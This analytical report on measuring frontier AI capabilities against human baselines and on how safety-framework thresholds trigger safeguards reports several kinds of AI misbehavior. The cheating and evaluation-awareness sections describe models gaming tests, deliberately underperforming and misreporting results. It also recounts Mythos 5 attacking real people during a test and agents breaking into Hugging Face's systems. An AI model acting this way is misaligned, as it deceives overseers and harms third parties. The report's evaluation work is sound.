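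Many extrapolation errors only shift the date when a capability is expected to arrive, which is another point in favor of extrapolating. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels. Epoch AI cites OSWorld, whose simple computer tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems scored a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people, even though AI time horizons on METR's software tasks were then far longer than two minutes. If horizons in some field are 30 times shorter than in software but grow equally fast, the field is about five doublings behind, a delay of 18 months at the current pace or 34 at the older one. By the end of 2025, the best AI score on OSWorld had reached 72.6%, about the same as the human score.

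This defense works better against people who ignore trends than against people who doubt a particular projection. A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose which years to include. In March 2025 the choice between a long trend and a short one mattered more than any other part of the calculation, and the right choice is easy to see only in hindsight. Forecasters need evidence whether they expect a slowdown or assume that the fastest recent trend will last.

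### How far ahead projections are useful

Using a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 7 changes the projected date by about seven months at two doublings, 19 months at 5.6 doublings, and more than three and a half years for tasks that take 125 working years. These differences don't account for any change in the growth rate. Projections of one or two doublings, or roughly the next year, are therefore precise enough for many plans, but projections beyond about two years are better treated as scenarios. Xavier notes that the OECD calls its own projections of task length illustrative, not predictive.

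Evaluators can use short projections to decide what to build. A new set of tasks might take six months to develop and need to stay useful for another year. Over those 18 months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 240 hours at the slower pace and 1,280 at the faster one. The set should therefore include tasks much longer than 240 hours, and its builders should plan to replace it early to avoid a gap like the one between METR's last two suites.

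Projections can also help evaluators schedule human baselines. If a model's score on a particular test is rising toward a likely human score, evaluators can estimate when the two will meet. A projected time horizon doesn't give this date, because it leaves out how often people succeed. If recruiting specialists takes six months, evaluators should start six months before the earliest plausible crossover date, since having a baseline too soon is a much smaller problem than getting one after the model has passed the human score.

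## When test results overstate or understate what a model can do

Even a well-designed comparison with people can rest on a misleading score. Scores are too high when the tasks are tidier than the real work they represent, or when a model passes by cheating. They are too low when evaluators don't get the model's best performance, when the developer already has a better model in house, or when the model deliberately underperforms because it recognizes the test. Scores that are too high lead evaluators to date when models surpassed people too early, and scores that are too low have the opposite effect.

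### Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI published an earlier round of 11 tasks in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about the same context as a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help.

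In one round of tests reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The models may have met the easier items, so 65% does not mean they are two-thirds of the way there. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Much of such a report could be sound, but a reader who trusted that finding would still be misled.

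The test is also harder on models than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always look out of reach. The employee standard is not a measured human baseline, and staff presumably miss some rubric items in their first drafts too, then fix them after a colleague comments. The results are good evidence that Epoch AI can't yet let models do these tasks unsupervised, but weaker evidence that a person with one attempt and no feedback would do better.

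### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers far more real work. OpenAI's researchers hand tasks to coding agents throughout the day, and the company estimates how often the agents finish without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

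Researchers choose what to delegate, so these rates differ from test scores. The success rate rises without any improvement in the models if researchers learn which jobs suit agents, and it understates improvement if they hand over harder jobs as agents improve. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may have affected the comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would make the rise in success more impressive. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

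Grading adds another uncertainty. OpenAI said in September that it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 20% of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI has since updated its method.

Measuring only unaided success also understates what agents contribute when people guide them. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, researchers still criticized the agents' judgment.

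According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings. The 26% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, so readers can't use the two figures to judge which company has automated more of its research.

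### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

Naam compares such company data with the time horizons that benchmarks suggest. The company data give the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real use at OpenAI and Google. To get the benchmark horizons, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into estimated horizons on METR's tasks. The table shows how many times longer the benchmark and forecast horizons are than those from the company data.

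| Horizon at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's real work | Compared with Google's real work |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark estimate for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row is the weakest comparison in the table. It implies that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But the 26.7-hour figure is an estimate converted from another index, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite that the conversion relies on. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured directly by May was just over three hours, for a preview of Mythos. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which benchmark figure is used.

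In an addendum, Naam responds to the objections that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. Anthropic has not published data detailed enough to test whether it is far ahead. But Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in Epoch AI's October round, which is evidence against a large lead on real work, at least among public models.

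The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR includes only tasks that it believes people can complete, but a busy researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or leave out information the agent needs. If more than 20% of requests are like that, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length.

As a rough check, the calculation below fits METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates for the two lengths of task, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints. It gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. That is between METR's original estimate of seven months and its latest estimate of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely grows over the same period, unless some of the tasks were impossible.

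| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the rest, March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 4 months |

These horizons are rough because they are all for tasks shorter than those in the data. Still, Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecast depends on the 80% success rate and on how many tasks were impossible. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible. The share of impossible tasks could be higher in vaguer kinds of work.

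METR and OpenAI probably also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the same task would get a much shorter time. If those researchers are three times as fast as METR's workers and 30% of their requests are impossible, Naam's same-model ratio of 33 would fall to about 2. But both assumptions favor the benchmarks, and METR also found that OpenAI's models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unaided in daily work, probably by a wide margin, but has not shown that real-world progress is slow.

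### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can do well on a test of knowledge without helping anyone do the related physical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published its first report on AI trends in December 2025. AISI found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond PhD-level expertise, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

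"Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have a model's help. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so current ones might help more. It was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. If half the novices had AI and 10% of the rest completed the tasks, AI would have had to raise completion to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The trial would probably have missed a real improvement from 10% to 15%.

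Novices may also get less out of a model than an experienced user would. The trial is therefore a realistic measure of how much the models helped beginners, but a poor estimate of what an expert could have done with them. Evaluators need results from both written tests and laboratory trials, because a high score on the former and a null result in the latter can both be correct.

### Cheating

A model cheats on a task when it passes without doing the task as intended, for instance by changing the tests that its code has to pass. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 15 of the 80. Its score is 80% if the evaluator ignores the cheating, 65% if the evaluator counts the cheated runs as failures, and 76% (65 of 85) if the evaluator excludes them.

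The right score depends on what it is used for. For someone who wants to use the model's work, it is the 65%, because the 15 results the model got by cheating are useless to them. But 65% may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those 15 tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Reviewers also miss some cheating. If they catch only two-thirds of it, the 15 cases they found suggest that there were about 22.

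Some models cheat far more often than others. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published "Frontier Hazard Tracker", which reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, so if each had the same number of runs, one scenario in which a model always cheats would add four percentage points to its cheating rate. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is smaller than that, so it may not hold on other tasks. A single scenario could not explain why one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as another.

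These rates come from Gray Swan's own safety tests, so an evaluator can't just subtract them from scores on other benchmarks. But they show that ignoring cheating would inflate some models' scores far more than others. A model that rarely cheats could then rank below a less capable one that cheats often. A comparison with people could also overstate a model's ability if the people did the tasks as intended and the model did not.

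### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can also fail to find an ability that a model has. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, training or more computing time. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software and 99.9% with another. An evaluator who had tried only the first would have underestimated what Astra could do.

The software around a model, called scaffolding, keeps improving after the model comes out, so a score from the week of release may be out of date within months even though the model hasn't changed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, identifies scaffolding as a key factor in pushing the frontier forward, according to techUK.

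Time limits can also make a test understate what a model can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Limiting both models to 40 minutes per task would probably have lowered Sol's score and made the difference between them look larger.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent try, it will usually fail a single test, but ten tries give it a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, so the gain is usually smaller. A single failed attempt is still very weak evidence that a model lacks an ability that would be dangerous if it worked even once.

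### The delay before public testing

Developers use their best models internally before outsiders can test them. OpenAI, for example, was running reinforcement learning experiments with GPT-6 Astra-class models by late July 2026, and on 7 August it tightened security because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Epoch AI published its test of Astra on staff work in late October, three months after those experiments. Part of that delay was unavoidable because OpenAI was still training the model in July. Google took much less time to move from a limited to a full release of Gemini 4 Argon, which Mantell and Stewart report reached partners on 30 September and the public on 13 October.

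If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month delay means the best internal models have horizons about 1.8 times as long as those of the best models that outsiders have measured. At the older rate of seven months, the factor is about 1.3. An outside evaluator can therefore only give a date by which AI had surpassed people, and this may have happened months earlier inside a company.

### Models that recognize a test

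Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, so this result does not show that the model recognizes tests of coding or science as often.

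A model can also suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to the effect on behavior. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and an AI judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

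cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's choices, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism, because readers need to know whether the model would have behaved worse, better or about the same without it. The 43% alone doesn't tell them how to adjust any other result.

It isn't obvious whether a test result overstates or understates what a model can do. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and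 colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

A model that recognizes a test of ability could also deliberately do badly on it, and its score would look exactly like that of a model without the ability. Evaluators have a particular reason to check for this when a low score would let a developer avoid stronger safeguards.

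### How evaluators can limit the errors

Evaluators can limit overstatement by testing a model on a random sample of real work and judging the results by the usual standard for accepting such work. The sample must be large enough to support the conclusion. If a model fails all of 11 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate on such work could still be as high as 24%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Evaluators should also keep tasks in the sample after models learn to do them. A person could try some of the failed requests in company data like OpenAI's to find out how many were impossible, which would settle much of the dispute over Naam's comparison.

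Evaluators need to check separately whether prior knowledge raised a model's score. Because models know a lot about the card game *Slay the Spire*, Epoch AI also had them play its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier. The top models did decently on the newer game, which suggests that they were not relying only on prior knowledge. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95% of runs at those settings, so in this case they would still be ahead after a correction for prior knowledge.

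Rechecking results after publication can also help. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. An evaluator who counted the results on the day of release would have overcounted by at least three.

When a model cheats on some runs, evaluators can publish its score both with and without those runs. They can then close the loophole and rerun those tasks to get a measured score instead of a range. If two reviewers independently check the same runs, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much cheating both missed.

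Understatement is harder to limit, because no evaluator can prove that better elicitation doesn't exist. Evaluators can check for it by measuring the score at several computing budgets. If the score stops rising, more computing time probably won't help much, though better software still might. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should report it as a minimum. Evaluators can also offer outside teams a prize for beating the published score with the same model. To reduce the delay before public testing, evaluators need access to internal models, which METR partly had at Anthropic. Without that access, they can at least state the date of the model they tested and allow for progress since then.

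Evaluators can measure the effect of evaluation awareness by running the same task with and without the details that make it look like a test. Random assignment matters because strange situations may cause both suspicion and bad behavior, which would make a simple comparison of suspicious and unsuspicious runs misleading. Without such an experiment, the range of possible rates of bad behavior is very wide. Suppose awareness shaped a choice in 43% of runs, and the model behaved badly in 3% of the others. Without awareness, the overall rate of bad behavior could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the affected runs had gone badly, to 45%, if all of them had.

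Evaluators can apply the same approach when comparing a model with people. Suppose people complete 68 of 100 tasks and a model completes 70, six of them by cheating. Counting the cheated runs as failures lowers the model's score to 64%. If doubling the computing budget then adds ten honest successes and the score is still rising, the model can complete at least 74% of the tasks. If testing on more tasks confirms these small differences, the evaluator should report that the model was behind people at the original budget and ahead at the larger one, with the cost of each.

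## How surpassing people enters deployment decisions

When a model surpasses a human baseline, its developer still has to decide whether to change who may use the model and with which safeguards. The result matters for safety mainly where human oversight or the limits of human ability had been preventing harm. For most tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets, outperforming people should not change access or safeguards.

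### When passing people changes what is safe

Some harms are rare partly because few people know how to cause them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. To build one today, even a team with millions of dollars would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Most of them would presumably refuse, and some would report the request. A model that matched these specialists at their part of the work would remove that obstacle, even if it did not surpass them.

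A second reason is that experts may no longer be able to catch a model's mistakes once it surpasses them. They may then approve work they can't judge, as already happens with some grading. This is most serious when the work is about safety. Anthropic expects that AI that automates AI research might also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It recommends that analysts in that case consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

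A model can also take over a job that protects people. Suppose a person who reviews code catches 90% of dangerous changes and a model catches 95%. Replacing the person with the model reduces the share missed from 10% to 5%. Keeping both would reduce it to 0.5% if their misses were independent (0.10 × 0.05). So the model being better is not a good reason to remove the person, unless the person costs too much or mostly misses the same changes as the model. If the model is reviewing code written by copies of itself, it might catch fewer than 95%, because the copies could share its blind spots.

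A company might also give a model such a job before it is as good as the person, because the model is cheaper. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI can cover such a model, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if they have only a "moderate capacity" for acting autonomously and deceptively.

### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

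Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises because AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. For example, by the time results came out from the trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory, developers had released better models than the ones tested. A government that waits for such trials will always have evidence about old models, but if it acts without them, it may lock in rules that don't work.

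If-then commitments reduce the need to agree on when a model will gain a certain ability. A developer or government agrees in advance that if a model shows the ability, certain safeguards must be in place before work on the model goes further. For example, suppose the safeguards would cost $100 million. The expected cost next year is $10 million for someone who sees a 10% chance of needing them by then, and $80 million for someone who sees an 80% chance. Both may find the commitment worthwhile even though they disagree about when the ability will arrive.

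Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that governments could use to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Xavier wants some triggers to be automatic, so that a given finding leads to tighter access, independent review or suspension without a new decision. Company policies leave more to judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. Automatic triggers are harder to dismiss under commercial pressure, but a faulty test would also set them off. A developer could combine the two approaches by applying temporary safeguards automatically while people examine the result.

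The commitment also lasts only as long as the developer is willing to keep it. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

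That could well be true, but it weakens the commitment where it would matter most, when a model is dangerous and a competitor is close behind. Anthropic does promise to follow the industry recommendations in some cases where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so, but it warns that it will often lack the information to know.

### From test to safeguard: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a capability threshold works, step by step. The company's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

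A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

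OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes later tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

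On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The threshold requires "many" systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so the company had to make a judgment and chose the cautious option. None of the published tests compared Astra with human hackers. The threshold did not require a human baseline, though one would have helped show how unusual the results were.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. The company had to design much of its response in that time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version of the framework set Critical thresholds without specifying the responses to them.

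The safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In a test that used tricks to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915⁸). OpenAI therefore also relies on separate programs that detect misuse, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

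A threshold like this does not protect against what a model does before someone tests it. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. This requirement would apply before any test has shown a dangerous ability, although OpenAI is still working out what the documents must contain.

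### Which thresholds refer to people

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. The table sorts some of the three companies' thresholds by what evaluators have to measure. OpenAI's thresholds come from the 2025 version of its framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

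| Threshold | What would meet it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Uplift |
| Anthropic: new types of weapon | A well-funded team can use the model in place of a leading specialist | Human performance |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Models can replace all research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Human performance or speed |
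| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Uplift |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | The model attacks well-protected systems without human help | Unaided ability |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Human performance or speed |
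| Google DeepMind: weapons and cyberattacks | The model's help adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Speed or human performance |

Companies mostly compare a model with people when it might replace them, and measure uplift when it might help them. Measuring uplift requires a different experiment from a human baseline, because evaluators have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

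Of the thresholds in the table, only OpenAI's "superhuman" research agent clearly requires a model to be better than people. The other thresholds that compare models with people require a model to be about as good, at an acceptable price. An evaluator who waited for a statistically significant lead over experts would therefore warn too late for most of these thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of such models can comply. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what models can do. They must also allow a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

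Along with measurement, the code requires signatories to estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier that their existing models have reached. This is sensible because some safeguards take longer to build than the time between two tests. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. Unlike the company's Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal limits for computing power.

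### The virology test and Claude Opus 4

In April 2025 Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, whose 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

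The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the model and the experts. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies exactly the true ones. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22% (0.74⁵), and someone who judged 85% correctly would score 44%. A model could therefore double the experts' score by being moderately better at judging each statement. It would still outperform them on knowledge that laboratory workers usually learn from experience.

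But beating the experts did not by itself lead to stronger safeguards. OpenAI released o3 that same month and judged that it had not reached the High level in biology. In July 2025 the company applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices.

Anthropic made a similar decision on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. These include stronger security against theft of the model and programs that block dangerous answers. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

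An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic judged this distance with many tests, including the virology test, where the experts' average was the cutoff for ruling out concern. A model with much less knowledge than virologists is unlikely to guide a novice through their work. A high score removes this reason for reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a model with more knowledge than virologists may still be unable to guide a novice.

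An uplift trial was closer to the actual threshold. Participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored an average of about 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. Anthropic considered this 2.5-fold uplift close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out the risk. But the groups were small, and producing a working weapon takes much more than a written plan.

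The later laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, but that doesn't make the precaution a mistake. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a miss. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion in damage. They are worth the money if the annual chance of such an attack without them is above 0.1%. No test of a few hundred questions or a few dozen people could show that the chance is below that, so for harms this large, "we can't rule it out" is a more workable standard than proof. But almost any capable model could meet that standard, so developers also need to say what evidence would let them remove a safeguard.

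### Anthropic's November 2026 declaration

The threshold that Anthropic declared met on 10 November 2026 concerns the pace of AI research. The table shows two ways to meet it, and Anthropic sets several conditions for the one based on speed. The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is the higher of the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

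Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, through threefold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time. Anthropic emphasizes that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. It had clarified the definition in April after readers found the original wording unclear.

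The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra concluded on 6 November that it had, based on METR's later estimate of about a doubling.

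No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold stated as one number requires a yes-or-no answer, but the evidence supports only a range. A company that wants to delay can always find a reasonable analysis that gives 1.9.

Anthropic avoided this problem by using the word "expect". It based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That assessment of one model is compatible with a decision based on a trend.

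Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for benchmark scores to show faster progress, because by then the research behind the scores is finished. According to Zinner, the company warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The drawback of relying on an expectation is that outsiders can't check it, especially as Anthropic redacted its forecasts and has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

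Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. Its plans at this level include doing ambitious security research, testing how Claude behaves, and logging all critical AI development, then using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. It also aims for its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its reward programs do. It plans to have at least one independent reviewer for its risk reports on this work.

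Some consequences are unclear, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. The policy's firmest requirement for outside review applies when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model. Another rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones did. An expectation about future models would not trigger that deadline. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but the July version of the policy was still in force.

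The declaration is evidence that a company will announce a threshold before its current models clearly meet it, but much weaker evidence that the announcement changes what the company does. The declaration also did not depend on AI surpassing researchers. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff, so anyone waiting for AI to surpass researchers would have had no warning yet.

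### How much margin to leave between tests

A model can pass a threshold between two tests, so developers need an alert that prompts them to act at some lower level of ability. If time horizons double every D months and developers test every I months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(I/D) between tests. The last column shows how low the alert would have to be if a horizon of 40 hours were dangerous. The 40-hour threshold is an example, and no company uses it.

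| Time between tests | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time | Alert level at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 4 hours |

These margins are large enough only if the developer measures perfectly and responds immediately. OpenAI took four weeks to go from its first warning about Astra to a release with new safeguards. With six months between tests and one month to respond, the margin grows to 2^(7/3.6), or 3.9. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of two, the margin rises to 7.7, and the alert level falls to about 5 hours.

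On this trend, the best models would pass the alert level nearly 11 months before they became dangerous. A developer who tested every six months could have costly safeguards in place for most of a year before needing them. Testing every month would cut the margin to 2.9, and safeguards would be in place less than six months early. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for frequent testing because it lets them wait longer before restricting a model.

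Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whose information can be up to 30 days old at publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. Without that analysis, public information about its models could be seven months out of date, long enough for horizons to grow nearly fourfold. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI develops rapidly, and Xavier proposes that public bodies review their controls every three or six months.

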